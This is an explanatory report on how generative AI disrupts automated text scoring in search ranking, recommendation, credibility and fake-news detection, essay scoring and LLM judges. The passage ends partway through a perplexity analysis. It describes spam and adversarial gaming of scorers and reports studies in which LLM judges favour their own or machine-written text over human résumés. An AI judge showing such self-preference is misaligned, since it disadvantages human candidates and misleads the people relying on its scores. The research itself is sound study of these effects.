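# How generative AI could disrupt automated content assessment in search ranking, recommendation, credibility scoring and fake-news detection

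## How automated systems score text and what their signals assume

Automated content assessment means using software to give a piece of text a number or a label, usually because there is far more text than people could read. A search engine scores web pages for relevance to a query. A news app scores articles by how likely a given reader is to open them, and a moderation tool may label a post as probably false. Such systems, called scorers here, have spread over the past 25 to 30 years, and *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation* (Bevilacqua, Oketch and colleagues, 2023) lists search, recommendation and the detection of web spam, phishing sites, deceptive reviews and fake news among their uses.

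Most of these systems were developed when people wrote nearly all text. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text, mostly from the web, to estimate how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far. It can write by repeatedly choosing a probable next word, and since late 2022 anyone with a browser has been able to generate text this way for almost nothing. In this report, "machine-written" describes text that comes mainly from a language model, not human text that a model has only polished. How reliable a score is for machine-written text depends on the signals used to compute it.

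### One web page in a search engine

Google's search engine is unusually well documented for a commercial one, mostly because the US government sued the company. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president, described the engine's main steps under oath (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). Some details will have changed since, but most large search engines follow the same order of steps.

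Suppose that a small household site publishes a page on removing limescale from kettles. Before anyone can find it through Google, Google has to crawl it (fetch a copy). The company crawls trillions of pages, scores them, and tries to keep those without value to users out of its index, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the same case. If the kettle page gets in, its words go into an inverted index, which lists the pages that contain each word. Google then answers a search for "kettle limescale" by finding pages that are on the lists for both words. Because the lists are too long to read in full, Google sorts them so that likely good pages come first, and stops when it has some tens of thousands. A page that is too far down the lists may be dropped at this point, before any system has compared its text with the query in detail.

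The best-known formula for ordering the candidate pages by their words alone is BM25. *Information Retrieval Meets Large Language Models* (Ai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) classes it with the traditional ranking models that came before machine learning. BM25 gives a page points for each query word it contains. Each repeat of a word adds fewer points than the last, so the tenth "limescale" adds very little. Words that are rare across the whole collection count for more than common ones, and BM25 lowers the scores of long pages because they tend to contain more of every word. It ignores grammar and word order, so shuffling the words on the kettle page would not change its score.

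Google's measure of topical match also draws on evidence from outside the page. The U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), a trial exhibit containing notes from the call, lists the measure's inputs as links that point to the page, the terms in the page's body, and how long past users stayed on it before returning to the results. Google combines this measure with Navboost, a system that stores 13 months of clicks, and with signals for location and links to narrow the tens of thousands of pages to several hundred.

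These methods do little for someone who searches for "white crust in kettle", because the kettle page never uses the word "crust". Dense retrieval handles this case. A neural network turns each text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers (a vector), so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A dense retriever computes one vector for the query and one for each passage, then ranks the passages by how well their vectors match the query's. "White crust" and "limescale" get similar vectors, so the retriever can find the kettle page. The network usually starts as a language model pre-trained on a large amount of general text. Engineers then give it relevance training, which means fine-tuning it on queries paired with passages that people marked as relevant. Google's system of this type, RankEmbed, was trained on search logs and human raters' scores. The U.S. District Court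 for the District of Columbia found that it needed a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models used and still gave better results. As a side effect of the general pre-training, some of these models tend to rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, which researchers call source bias.

Larger models then re-rank the top results. A trade-press summary of the testimony, *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak*, explains that one of them, RankBrain, adjusts only the first 20 or 30 results because running it on hundreds would cost too much. Another, DeepRank, uses BERT, a language model that Google built for reading text rather than writing it. Google trains both on users' searches and clicks, then fine-tunes them on quality ratings from a pool of about 16,000 human testers. Nayak thought it risky to leave the whole ranking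 to such models because they are hard to control.

Relevance is only part of the final score. Google also estimates a page's quality, meaning how far a reader can trust it. The engineer's notes describe this score as largely static and largely about the site rather than the query. One of its inputs is PageRank, which reflects how many links lead to a page and how important their sources are. In its public guide to its ranking systems, Google instead emphasizes that the systems work on individual pages, adding that site-wide signals "are also used". The two accounts are compatible, but the weights are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much the text itself counts. Separate systems look for spam. The kettle page's wording largely decides whether it becomes a candidate, and then the site's reputation, its links and its record of clicks can raise or lower the page's position.

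### Scoring without a query

A news recommender relies on the reader's history because it has no search query. In a typical design, a neural network computes an embedding for each article from its headline and text, then combines the embeddings of the articles a reader has opened into a single vector for that reader. The closer a new article's embedding is to that vector, the higher the estimated chance of a click, and the feed shows the articles with the highest estimates. The model is trained on logs of which headlines readers saw and which they opened, sometimes with reading time added. These logs don't record whether an article was accurate. Clicks by other readers also affect the score, but an article that is ten minutes old has hardly any, so its score depends mostly on its text and publisher.

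A classifier is a model that sorts its inputs into categories. A credibility classifier sorts texts into credible and not credible, with labels such as propaganda or rumour. People first label a few thousand examples, and training adjusts the model until its output fits the labels. The model learns whatever features happen to separate the two groups of examples. It then gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, and its operator decides how high the score must be for the text to be flagged. In the older designs that Bevilacqua and colleagues review, an engineer chose the features by hand: the number of words, their average length and the number of spelling mistakes. Later neural networks learned their own features from sequences of words. The current standard is to fine-tune a pre-trained model such as BERT on the labelled examples, so the score also depends on what the model learned about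 language in general before it saw any labels.

Fake-news detectors are credibility classifiers for news stories, and much depends on where their labels come from. Fact-checkers' verdicts are careful but slow to produce. A faster method is to label by publisher, so that every story from a disreputable site counts as fake. The simplest detectors read only the story. They have no access to the events it describes, so they mostly learn how false stories tended to look in their training data, with features such as sensational words, stray capitals and no named sources. More elaborate detectors also use information about who shared the story and how it spread, or retrieve other documents and compare the story's claims with them.

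All of these classifiers make two kinds of mistake, which a single accuracy figure lumps together. The false positive rate is the share of truthful texts that a detector wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of false texts that it misses. For a detector of machine-written text, these are the shares of human-written texts it flags and of machine-written texts it misses. Suppose a detector with a false positive rate of 5 per cent and a false negative rate of 20 per cent checks 1,000 articles, of which 100 are false. It catches 80 of the false articles but also flags 45 of the 900 true ones, so more than a third of its 125 flags are wrong. If false articles were rarer, a larger share of the flags would be wrong, even with both rates unchanged.

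An adversarial example is a text that a person or program has deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels it even though its meaning stays the same. If a classifier flags "Doctors are hiding the shocking truth about this vaccine" but passes "Physicians are concealing the startling truth about this vaccine", the second sentence is an adversarial example.

### Fluency and what it used to cost

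Fluency, unlike truth, has a standard measure that needs only the text and a language model. Perplexity says how surprising a text is to a given model. Let p₁ be the probability the model gave to the first word, p₂ the probability it gave to the second word after seeing the first, and so on up to word n. Then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a language model assigns the words in "Thank you very much" probabilities of 1/16, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2 (invented numbers). Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words. Replacing "much" with "slowly", which has a probability of 1/512, raises the perplexity to 16. Low perplexity means the text is predictable. Language models favour probable words when they generate text, so their output tends to have low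 perplexity. Some detectors of machine-written text rely on this, although plenty of careful human prose is predictable too.

Software can easily detect predictable wording, good organisation and a close fit to the topic, but it has trouble detecting care and accuracy. The scorers described above work well enough because the qualities they can detect used to correlate, at least weakly, with the ones they can't. The usual explanation for this link is the effort that writing took. Someone who knows about kettles can write a clear page on limescale in an hour, while someone who doesn't would have to read up first, and most such people never bother. Economists, following Michael Spence's 1973 work, call this a costly signal, meaning one that is informative because it is harder to produce for those who lack the quality it is supposed to show. Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024), in *Sociotechnical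 Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, apply the idea to readers, who could use style and comprehensiveness to help decide whether to trust a document as long as writing one took real time. When a long article takes almost no effort to produce, readers can no longer easily tell whether it rests on research or on a short prompt.

The cost of producing text was never a strong filter. Around 2008, according to the engineer in the U.S. Department of Justice exhibit, content farms were paying students 50 cents an article and publishing thousands of articles on each topic, and Google set up its page-quality team in response. Language models lowered the price further, but the larger change is probably that the text is now nearly always polished, which students' work at that rate rarely was.

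There are some decent measurements of how much information the effort of writing conveyed, though they come from hiring and science rather than web search. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, a marketplace where coders bid for small jobs with a short written proposal, and measured how closely each proposal fitted the job post. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had reason to pay for tailoring because it was correlated with effort, which was correlated with completing the job successfully. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and it no longer predicted whether a hired worker would complete the job. In a simulation of the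 same market without the written signal, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. The simulation describes a limiting case and depends on the model behind it, but the loss of predictive power was observed in the data.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform around April 2023, when it gave some of its paying members a tool that wrote their cover letters. They measured tailoring by counting shared keywords weighted by rarity, a method similar to BM25. The correlation between tailoring and being contacted by the employer fell by 52 per cent. Only about 17 per cent of letters came from the tool, but the correlation also fell for letters written without it. Employers could not see who had used the tool, and they seem to have discounted tailoring in every letter. *Generative AI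 & Two Forms of Decoupling* (Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour, 2026) makes the general point that the mere availability of AI can weaken a text as evidence of what lies behind it, even when the writer used none. Employers turned instead to workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22 per cent. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages over the months they observed, perhaps because employers could rely on those scores.

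Older text scorers count features such as sentence length and word length. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested how such features relate to the quality of scientific papers, having called precise writing a "very imperfect" proxy for the care behind research. They scored the abstracts of preprints in three large archives for complexity, using sentence length and syllables per word, and checked which preprints were later published in a journal or at a conference. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of language-model use, but with a lower chance among papers that showed signs of it. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same pattern. The study is observational, its data stop in June 2024, and its method for detecting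 language-model use works on abstracts and misses heavily edited text. Its results suggest that a scorer trained on papers from the 2010s to reward longer sentences and words would tend to favor the weaker work among newer papers.

These results may not carry over directly to search engines and detectors. Employers and referees can adjust, and on Freelancer.com the change was visible within a month, whereas a trained model gives the same text the same score until someone retrains it. Google regularly retrains RankBrain on fresh data, but a fake-news detector that a university group built in 2019 may never have been retrained. Search engines do have signals that don't depend on the effort of writing, such as links and a site's history, much as the employers had reputation scores. Systems that score only the text should therefore be the most exposed to text that takes little effort to produce.

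### Unintended shifts and deliberate gaming

The owner of the household site might have a language model write the kettle page to save time, and the advice might be correct. If a scorer rates this page higher or lower than it would have rated the same advice in the owner's own words, the ranking has shifted without anyone trying to shift it. Bevilacqua and colleagues expect many such "unintended and uninvited" disruptions to text scoring, including in search relevance, content recommendation, credibility assessment and fake-news detection. They extrapolated from experiments on scoring student essays, so their claim about these other systems is a forecast. A shift can also come through the training data. Mitra and colleagues point out that people who get their answer from a chatbot click on fewer search results, which leaves a search engine with less of the feedback it learns from, even if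 the chatbot works as intended.

Deliberate gaming, which means producing or altering a text for the sake of its score, is much older than language models. Google's *Detecting spam to bring you relevant and reliable results* lists pages that repeat keywords over and over and pages that show Google's crawler something different from what visitors see. It also describes how spammers began paying each other for links after Google's founders published the PageRank paper in 1999. Google now counts 40 billion spammy pages a day. Bevilacqua and colleagues expect language models to disrupt the economics of fraud, because good-looking content no longer takes skill to make. Mitra and colleagues add that the same models could simulate users and fake their clicks. Language models would then affect even signals that don't depend on the text.

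Unintended shifts in scores and deliberate gaming call for different remedies. An unintended shift doesn't change in response to being studied, so engineers can collect pairs of human-written and machine-written texts with the same content, measure the gap in scores, and retrain the scorer to close it. Someone who is gaming the scorer will react to the correction. That is why Google says it has to be careful about revealing how its ranking works, and why a defence that does well against last year's spam may do badly against next year's. The two problems are harder to separate on the web, where many sites publish thousands of machine-written pages for advertising income without trying to trick any particular signal. One such page about kettles may match the honest owner's page so closely that a scorer that reads only the text cannot tell them apart.

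## Quality scorers trained on human writing

In 2020, web pages that looked machine-written were usually bad, so software could use signs of machine writing to estimate a page's quality. Bahri, Metzler and colleagues at Google tested this on 500 million English pages in *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality* (2020). They used a detector that OpenAI had trained to tell human writing from the output of GPT-2, its 2019 language model. They treated the detector's score as a measure of how well each page was written, so nobody had to label pages as good or bad.

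To check the measure, the researchers ranked the pages by score and drew 35 from the 0.5 per cent that looked least like GPT-2's output, 35 from the middle and 35 from the 0.5 per cent that looked most like it. Two people rated the language on these 105 pages, giving 0 to incomprehensible or illogical text, 1 to text with frequent errors and 2 to reasonably good writing. The correlation between the detector's three groups and the average ratings was 0.74 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.64 to 0.82), compared with 0.45 (0.31 to 0.58) for a spam classifier.

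These figures probably overstate how well the detector would have done on ordinary pages. Two-thirds of the sample came from the extremes of the ranking, where differences are easiest to see. The researchers dropped every page under 7,500 characters, although low-quality pages were most common at around 3,000 characters. The spam classifier was a weak baseline because it was trained on emails from Enron, an energy company, not web pages. The raters judged only the language, so a fluent page of false medical advice would have scored a 2.

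The pages with the highest scores included text apparently machine-translated from English into another language and back, sites selling essays to students, strings of search keywords, and gibberish hidden in pornographic pages. Much of this probably didn't come from a neural language model. The detector flagged it because GPT-2's output was often incoherent in similar ways. Later models write coherently, so a detector that finds their text no longer also finds bad pages.

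### Essay scorers and ChatGPT

By 2023, some scorers were giving machine-written text higher marks than human text. The evidence comes from automated essay scoring, which testing organisations had long used to help mark exams. Bevilacqua and colleagues studied essay scoring because thousands of expert-marked essays were already public, along with their prompts, which they could also give to ChatGPT.

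The study's dataset contains 18,460 essays on 68 prompts in six genres: arguments, comments, letters, stories, suggestions and responses to a reading passage. Humans wrote 15,437 of the essays. Most of these came from American pupils in grades 7 to 10, and the rest came from a Cambridge exam for learners of English. ChatGPT answered the same prompts ten times each in new conversations, producing 1,537 essays with GPT-3.5 and 1,486 with GPT-4.

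The researchers trained seven scorers on the human essays alone: three that used hand-chosen features, including words from psychological word lists; two older neural networks; and two pre-trained transformers, BERT and its successor RoBERTa. GPT models use the same type of network. The transformers' scores matched the expert marks most closely. On the American essays, BERT's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the expert marks, compared with 0.66 to 0.74 for the five older scorers. The gap was much wider on the Cambridge essays, where BERT reached 0.52 and the older scorers 0.12 to 0.32.

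A plain comparison of average scores would have mixed several things together. ChatGPT tends to write more than pupils do, some prompts attract higher marks than others, and some scorers are stricter. Bevilacqua and colleagues therefore fitted a mixed-effects model, with one row of data for each pairing of an essay and a scorer:

score = genre + author + scorer + interactions of these three + length + collection + prompt + error

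Here "author" means human or GPT, and "collection" means American or Cambridge. Prompt is a random effect, which gives each prompt its own baseline. An interaction lets the effect of one factor depend on another, so the interaction of author and scorer measures whether the score gap between human and GPT essays depends on the scoring software.

Whether human or GPT-3.5 essays scored higher depended on the type of scorer. The two transformers scored GPT-3.5's essays 10 to 15 per cent higher than human essays. BERT, for example, gave GPT-3.5's essays an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1 and human essays 0.68. The feature-based scorers favoured human essays by about the same margin, and the older neural networks favoured them by 26 to 32 per cent.

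The model adjusts for length, which had by far the strongest effect, so these are gaps between essays of equal length. Before any adjustment, scorers of all three types typically gave ChatGPT's essays higher marks than the experts had given the American pupils. The adjustment removes the credit ChatGPT earns by writing more, so it may account for some of the older scorers' apparent preference for human writing. Scorers in actual use don't adjust for length.

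The pattern also varied by genre. Every scorer rated GPT's responses to a reading passage higher than the human ones, with the transformers favoring GPT by about 10 points out of 100. The transformers also scored GPT's stories about 15 points higher and its arguments considerably higher. They rated human and GPT letters, comments and suggestions about equally, while the older scorers rated GPT's much lower.

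Bevilacqua and colleagues favor familiarity as the explanation. Before being trained on essays, BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained on Wikipedia and books, RoBERTa also on news and web pages, and GPT models learned from much of the same material. A scorer might then give higher marks to text that resembles its pretraining data. To look for signs of this, the researchers examined BERT's attention weights, which govern how strongly the network draws on each word. BERT attended to words such as "bronte" and "hastings" that occur only in GPT's essays, so if it learned them at all, it did so in pretraining. But among the words whose frequency differed most between human and GPT essays, BERT nearly always attended to them more in the human essays. Attention to a word also doesn't show whether the word raised the mark, so the explanation remains a guess. Familiarity could also explain why the transformers'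 preference was weaker for GPT-4's essays than for GPT-3.5's, if GPT-4's training data overlapped less with theirs.

### Whether the machine-written essays were better

A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT wrote better essays than 13-year-olds and learners of English. Nobody marked the GPT essays by hand, so the experiment can't rule this out. Bevilacqua and colleagues themselves suggest that the transformers may just be better at recognising quality in unfamiliar text.

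Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, supplied the missing human marks for a different test, the GRE, which many American graduate schools use in admissions. Ten language models each wrote 200 essays on two real GRE prompts. The test's professional raters scored them from 0 to 6 without knowing that a machine had written any of them, and so did e-rater, the software that helps to score the real exam. E-rater's average was higher for all ten models. Five of them show the range:

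| Model that wrote the essays | Human raters | E-rater | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 1.5 (2024) | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 4.42 | 5.00 | 0.58 |
| Llama, first version (2023) | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

The better models wrote competent essays, but e-rater still scored them too high. Its features include counts of errors in grammar, punctuation, usage and style, the number and length of an essay's sections, and average word length. On human essays, these features track raters' marks well, presumably because people who make few errors usually also have something to say. Zhong and colleagues describe the machine-written essays as nearly impeccable in language but shallow in meaning. The Llama essays show the problem most clearly, since raters gave most of them a 1 or a 2 and e-rater gave most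 of them a 4 or a 5. The exact size of the excess is uncertain because the study relies on e-rater's earlier record for human essays and did not score a new batch alongside the machine-written ones.

E-rater is feature-based, but it erred in the opposite direction from the feature-based scorers in the 2023 experiment. The length adjustment may explain part of the difference. The features themselves may also contribute, because a scorer that checks for particular words won't find them in text with a different vocabulary. Knowing the type of software isn't enough to predict whether it will score machine-written text too high or too low.

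Bevilacqua and colleagues forecast similar disruption in search, recommendation, credibility assessment and fake-news detection because these systems use similar models and genres of text. The forecast needs a separate test in each system. An essay scorer learns to reward good writing, but the other systems learn from different kinds of labels, so fluent text could raise, lower or barely affect their scores. Neural search models do share the general pre-training that the familiarity explanation depends on.

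### Language models as judges

Since 2023 many organisations have replaced purpose-built scorers with a general language model and a written instruction, such as "choose the stronger of these two answers". Researchers call this LLM-as-a-judge. It needs no marked examples, so it is cheap to set up, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) compares GPT-4 with e-rater, a purpose-built scorer, on test-takers' essays. For both the GRE and Praxis, a test for teachers, e-rater agreed more closely with human raters, by over 0.1 on a standard agreement scale with a maximum of 1.

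A judge of this kind may score text that it wrote, or text much like its own. The largest measured effect comes from hiring. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés written by people before language models were common. They removed each opening summary and had several language models write a new one from the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one and picked the stronger.

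Xu and colleagues define self-preference as a judge's chance of picking its own summary minus its chance of picking the other one. After they controlled for length, tone, grammar and closeness to the rest of the résumé, the larger models' self-preference over human text ranged from 67 to 82 per cent. GPT-4o scored highest, which means it would pick its own summary about 91 times in 100. Smaller models showed much less self-preference. For three of the larger models, people also compared the summaries without knowing who wrote them, and the models still picked their own even where these annotators thought the human one was better.

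Some of this gap may reflect real quality. The human summaries ranged from 3 words to over 1,200, while every machine-written one drew on the whole résumé and had a sensible length. Word counts and tone scores can't capture everything that makes a summary useful. When the models only revised the human summaries, the preference shrank but remained large for most models. Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations, with five human-written and five machine-written versions of the same candidates competing for four interviews. Candidates were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation, if the model judging them had written their text.

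The same judges were less consistent when language models wrote both summaries. With the quality controls in place, DeepSeek-V3 picked its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 percentage points, while GPT-4o tended to pick DeepSeek-V3's over its own. Measured against the human annotators' choices, none of the three models tested showed a statistically significant preference for its own summaries. The résumé results therefore look more like a preference for machine-written text in general than for a model's own work.

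Research on self-preference proper has had to deal with the same difficulty as the essay studies, because a good model that often picks its own answers may simply be right. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes subtracting a reference judgement of each answer's quality from the judge's own score. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this correction leaves another problem. Self-preference does harm when the judge's own answer is the worse one, and those tend to be the questions that the judge finds hard, where it might vote almost at random. They therefore compared two probabilities for each question that a judge had got wrong:

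surplus = P(vote for its own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

The judge's own answer and another model's answer each competed against the same better answer. Over 37,448 comparisons, which repeated four earlier experiments, only 10.4 per cent of the self-preference measured by the old method remained. One Llama model had given its own wrong answers to reading questions 34 per cent of the vote, but it gave other models' wrong answers about 8 points more, so the 34 per cent was not evidence of self-preference. Some models, particularly larger ones in the Qwen family, still clearly favoured their own answers. The test has no bearing on the résumé findings, because a judge that favoured all machine-written text over human text would not favour its own answers over other models' answers.

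Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, controlled for quality in another way. They had a judge from each of four families of open models compare answers from all four families, with no judge marking its own output. They then measured how much more support each family's answers received from the judge of the same family than from the other three judges. Since the answers are the same in both cases, their quality cancels out. The extra support averaged 6.7 percentage points and was positive for all four families. It stayed about the same when the researchers also controlled for human readers' verdicts. Inconsistency was a larger problem, as the judges named a different winner in 55 per cent of cases when the two answers swapped places.

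Awuni and colleagues also measured familiarity, which Bevilacqua and colleagues could only guess at, by recording the probability each judge assigned to each answer. Answers from the judge's own family were more predictable to it, with a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for answers from other families. Controlling for this difference reduced the same-family effect by 61 per cent. This is consistent with judges giving higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, but it doesn't show that predictability causes the higher scores.

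Statements about authorship can also shift scores, so predictable wording can't be the only cause of self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections instead of generated prose, so that writing style could not affect the results. Self-preference disappeared when the judges had no information about the source. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and attributing it to another source lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

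More capable models don't seem to be fairer judges. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared 20 models on pairs of answers of nearly equal quality and found that stronger models often favoured their own answers at least as much as weaker ones did. They measured quality by averaging the scores of two other language models, which agreed with human groupings in about 80 per cent of deliberately difficult cases. Having the judge compare the answers on one dimension at a time cut the bias by 31.5 per cent on average.

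Xu and colleagues had greater but uneven success by simply telling models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. This lowered one Llama model's self-preference from 79 to 30 per cent, but GPT-4o's only from 82 to 61. Letting two very small models vote alongside GPT-4o reduced its self-preference to 30 per cent. The voting may be less useful than it sounds, because a judge that picks at random also shows no self-preference. Yang and colleagues guard against this problem by first checking that a judge can tell clearly good answers from clearly bad ones.

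### Human marks as the standard

Most of these studies treat human judgement as the measure of real quality, but it can be a poor measure in essay marking. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), five experienced markers graded short physics essays without knowing who wrote them. Human-written essays averaged 66.2 out of 100 and machine-written ones 66.4. Five language models from late 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave the machine-written essays lower marks than the human ones in nearly every condition, the reverse of the résumé study's finding. The difference may be due to the newer models or to the task, since these judges had instructions to assess scientific correctness.

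But the human markers hardly agreed about which essays were better (the average rank correlation between two markers was 0.05). Their equal averages could mean that the essays were equally good, or that the marks carried almost no information about quality. The models' rankings were no closer to the human consensus. When Yeadon and colleagues showed the models a few marked examples, the models' average mark rose from about 52 to 64, close to the human average of 66, but their ranking of the essays did not improve, which a comparison of averages alone would have missed.

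Human readers also react to signs of machine authorship. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. In the final year, 56 per cent of applicants submitted at least one essay that a commercial detector flagged as mainly machine-written, although the programme forbade AI. The researchers scored every essay with a language model, weighting its grades to match those of admissions officers. The scores rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, mostly for grammar, style and clarity.

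Yet applicants with machine-written essays were less likely to get in. Each such essay was associated with a 1.5-percentage-point lower chance of admission, after adjustment for about 400 other facts about the application. Among essays of equal measured quality, the gap was 2.6 points per essay, or about 6 points for a typical applicant who used AI. The data are observational, so some unmeasured difference between applicants could explain the gap. But in an experiment, the admissions officers recognised machine-written essays better than chance. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected were machine-written, even after adjustment for measured quality and actual authorship. Part of that penalty may be for breaking the rules. After seeing the results, the programme overhauled its admissions process.

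## Why neural search models can favour machine-written passages

Essay scorers built on BERT gave ChatGPT's essays higher marks than pupils' essays, but ChatGPT may have written better ones. Search studies largely avoid this problem by comparing a human-written passage with a language model's rewrite of it. Many dense retrievers rank the rewrite higher, a tendency called source bias. There is little dispute that the most commonly tested retrievers have this bias, but researchers disagree about its cause. If it comes from pre-training, nearly every neural search model should have it, whereas if it comes from the later relevance training, engineers could reduce it by changing the data used at that stage.

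### Two versions in one ranking

*Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) started from two collections of text that people wrote before language models were common. SciFact has 5,183 abstracts of scientific papers and 300 test queries, each a claim that needs evidence. NQ320K has 109,739 passages from Wikipedia and 7,830 questions. Both collections record which passages are relevant to each query, usually only one.

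The researchers gave every passage to Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with the instruction "Please rewrite the following text". They also had ChatGPT rewrite the SciFact passages, but not the larger collection, because of the cost. Each rewrite kept its original's relevance label, since the two should contain the same information, so nobody had to judge 100,000 new passages. They then put both versions of every passage into one collection and ran the queries. A retriever that responded only to meaning would rank the original and the rewrite first about equally often.

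This design works only if the rewrites keep the meaning. A typical SciFact rewrite kept about 80 per cent of the original's distinct words, and a typical NQ320K rewrite about 60 per cent. Dai and colleagues also ran the same queries on each collection separately. ANCE, an early dense retriever, put a relevant passage first for 38.7 per cent of SciFact queries when it searched only human-written abstracts and 41.0 per cent when it searched only rewrites. On NQ320K the figures were 50.6 and 49.3 per cent. So the rewrites were about as easy to find as the originals when the two didn't compete.

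*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) repeated the test and found that the gap appeared when the collection mixed human and machine-written passages. On SciFact, ANCE's top result was the human version of a relevant passage for 15.3 per cent of queries and the machine-written version for 24.7 per cent. The total, 40 per cent, means ANCE found the right content about as often as before, but more often in the machine-written version. All three retrievers that were rerun favoured machine-written passages on both SciFact and NQ320K, although TAS-B's gap on NQ320K was small, with 25.7 per cent for human versions and 27.6 per cent for machine-written ones.

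A very small score advantage can be enough for a neural search model to rank a machine-written passage above a human-written version. Two versions of the same passage get nearly equal scores, so a slight but consistent advantage for one decides which comes first. The same advantage would rarely lift a passage above one that answers the query much better.

Dai and colleagues later built a larger benchmark called Cocktail, with 16 datasets and results for more than ten retrieval models. It pairs human-written passages with machine rewrites in fields such as finance, medicine and fact-checking, and most of the later experiments use it.

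### Measuring the preference

Search researchers usually score a ranked list with NDCG, which gives credit for each relevant passage and more credit for a higher rank. To measure source bias, Dai and colleagues calculate NDCG twice for the same mixed ranking. One calculation counts only the human versions as relevant and the other counts only the machine-written versions. They then compare the two scores:

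relative difference = (human NDCG − machine NDCG) / average of the two × 100

Negative values mean a preference for machine-written text. For ANCE on SciFact, the difference of −9.4 divided by the average of 20.0 gives −47. Xion and Nejdl print the formula with the sum of the two scores as the divisor, which would give −23.5, but the figures they report, including −47.0 for this case, are consistent with dividing by the average. The scale therefore runs from −200 to 200, which makes differences look larger than they would on the usual scale of −100 to 100.

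The relative difference also becomes unstable when a retriever finds few relevant passages of either kind. A newer measure, the normalized discounted source ratio (NDSR), ignores relevance and asks only how much of the top of the list each source occupies. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Data, Not Model*, use it to compare 13 retrievers. They credit it to earlier work on word-matching search, *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025). The passage at rank i gets a weight of 1/log₂(1 + i), and

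NDSR of a source = weights of that source's passages in the top k / weights of all k passages

ΔNDSR = NDSR of human text − NDSR of machine-written text

In a list of five, the weights are 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39, which add up to 2.95. Suppose machine-written passages are at ranks 1, 3 and 4. Their weights add up to 1.93, so their NDSR is 0.655. The human-written passages at ranks 2 and 5 have the remaining 0.345, so ΔNDSR is about −0.31.

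This is a much stronger preference than most retrievers show. The five relevance-trained retrievers that Huang and colleagues tested averaged between −0.10 and −0.12 across 14 datasets. At −0.10, machine-written passages hold 55 per cent of the weighted places and human-written ones 45 per cent. The measure needs to be read alongside NDCG because it ignores relevance, so a poor retriever that fills its list with irrelevant human-written passages would appear to favour human authors.

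### Perplexity as a cause

Dai and colleagues suggested two related reasons for the bias. The embeddings of rewritten passages seemed to contain less noise, which could make them easier to match with a query, and the rewrites had lower perplexity, meaning that their wording was easier for a language model to predict. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) pursued the second reason in *Perplexity-Trap* and argued that retrievers overrate text because it is predictable.

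In the first experiment, Llama 2 rewrote the same passages at several temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a language model picks less probable words. Lower temperatures produced more predictable (lower-perplexity) text, which ANCE scored as more relevant. The correlation between perplexity and relevance score was stronger than −0.8 in all three datasets. But it was calculated from the averages for each temperature. Averaging removes nearly all the other differences between passages, so the correlation doesn't show how much perplexity affects any one passage's score.

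A higher temperature might also change the meaning slightly. To deal with this, Wang and colleagues used an instrumental variable, a method that economists use when they can't run a clean experiment. It needs something that changes the suspected cause and can affect the outcome in no other way. Here the instrument is the source of the passage, coded 1 for machine-written and 0 for human-written, and the estimate has two stages:

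1. perplexity = β₁ × source + remainder
2. relevance score = β₂ × perplexity predicted in stage 1 + remainder

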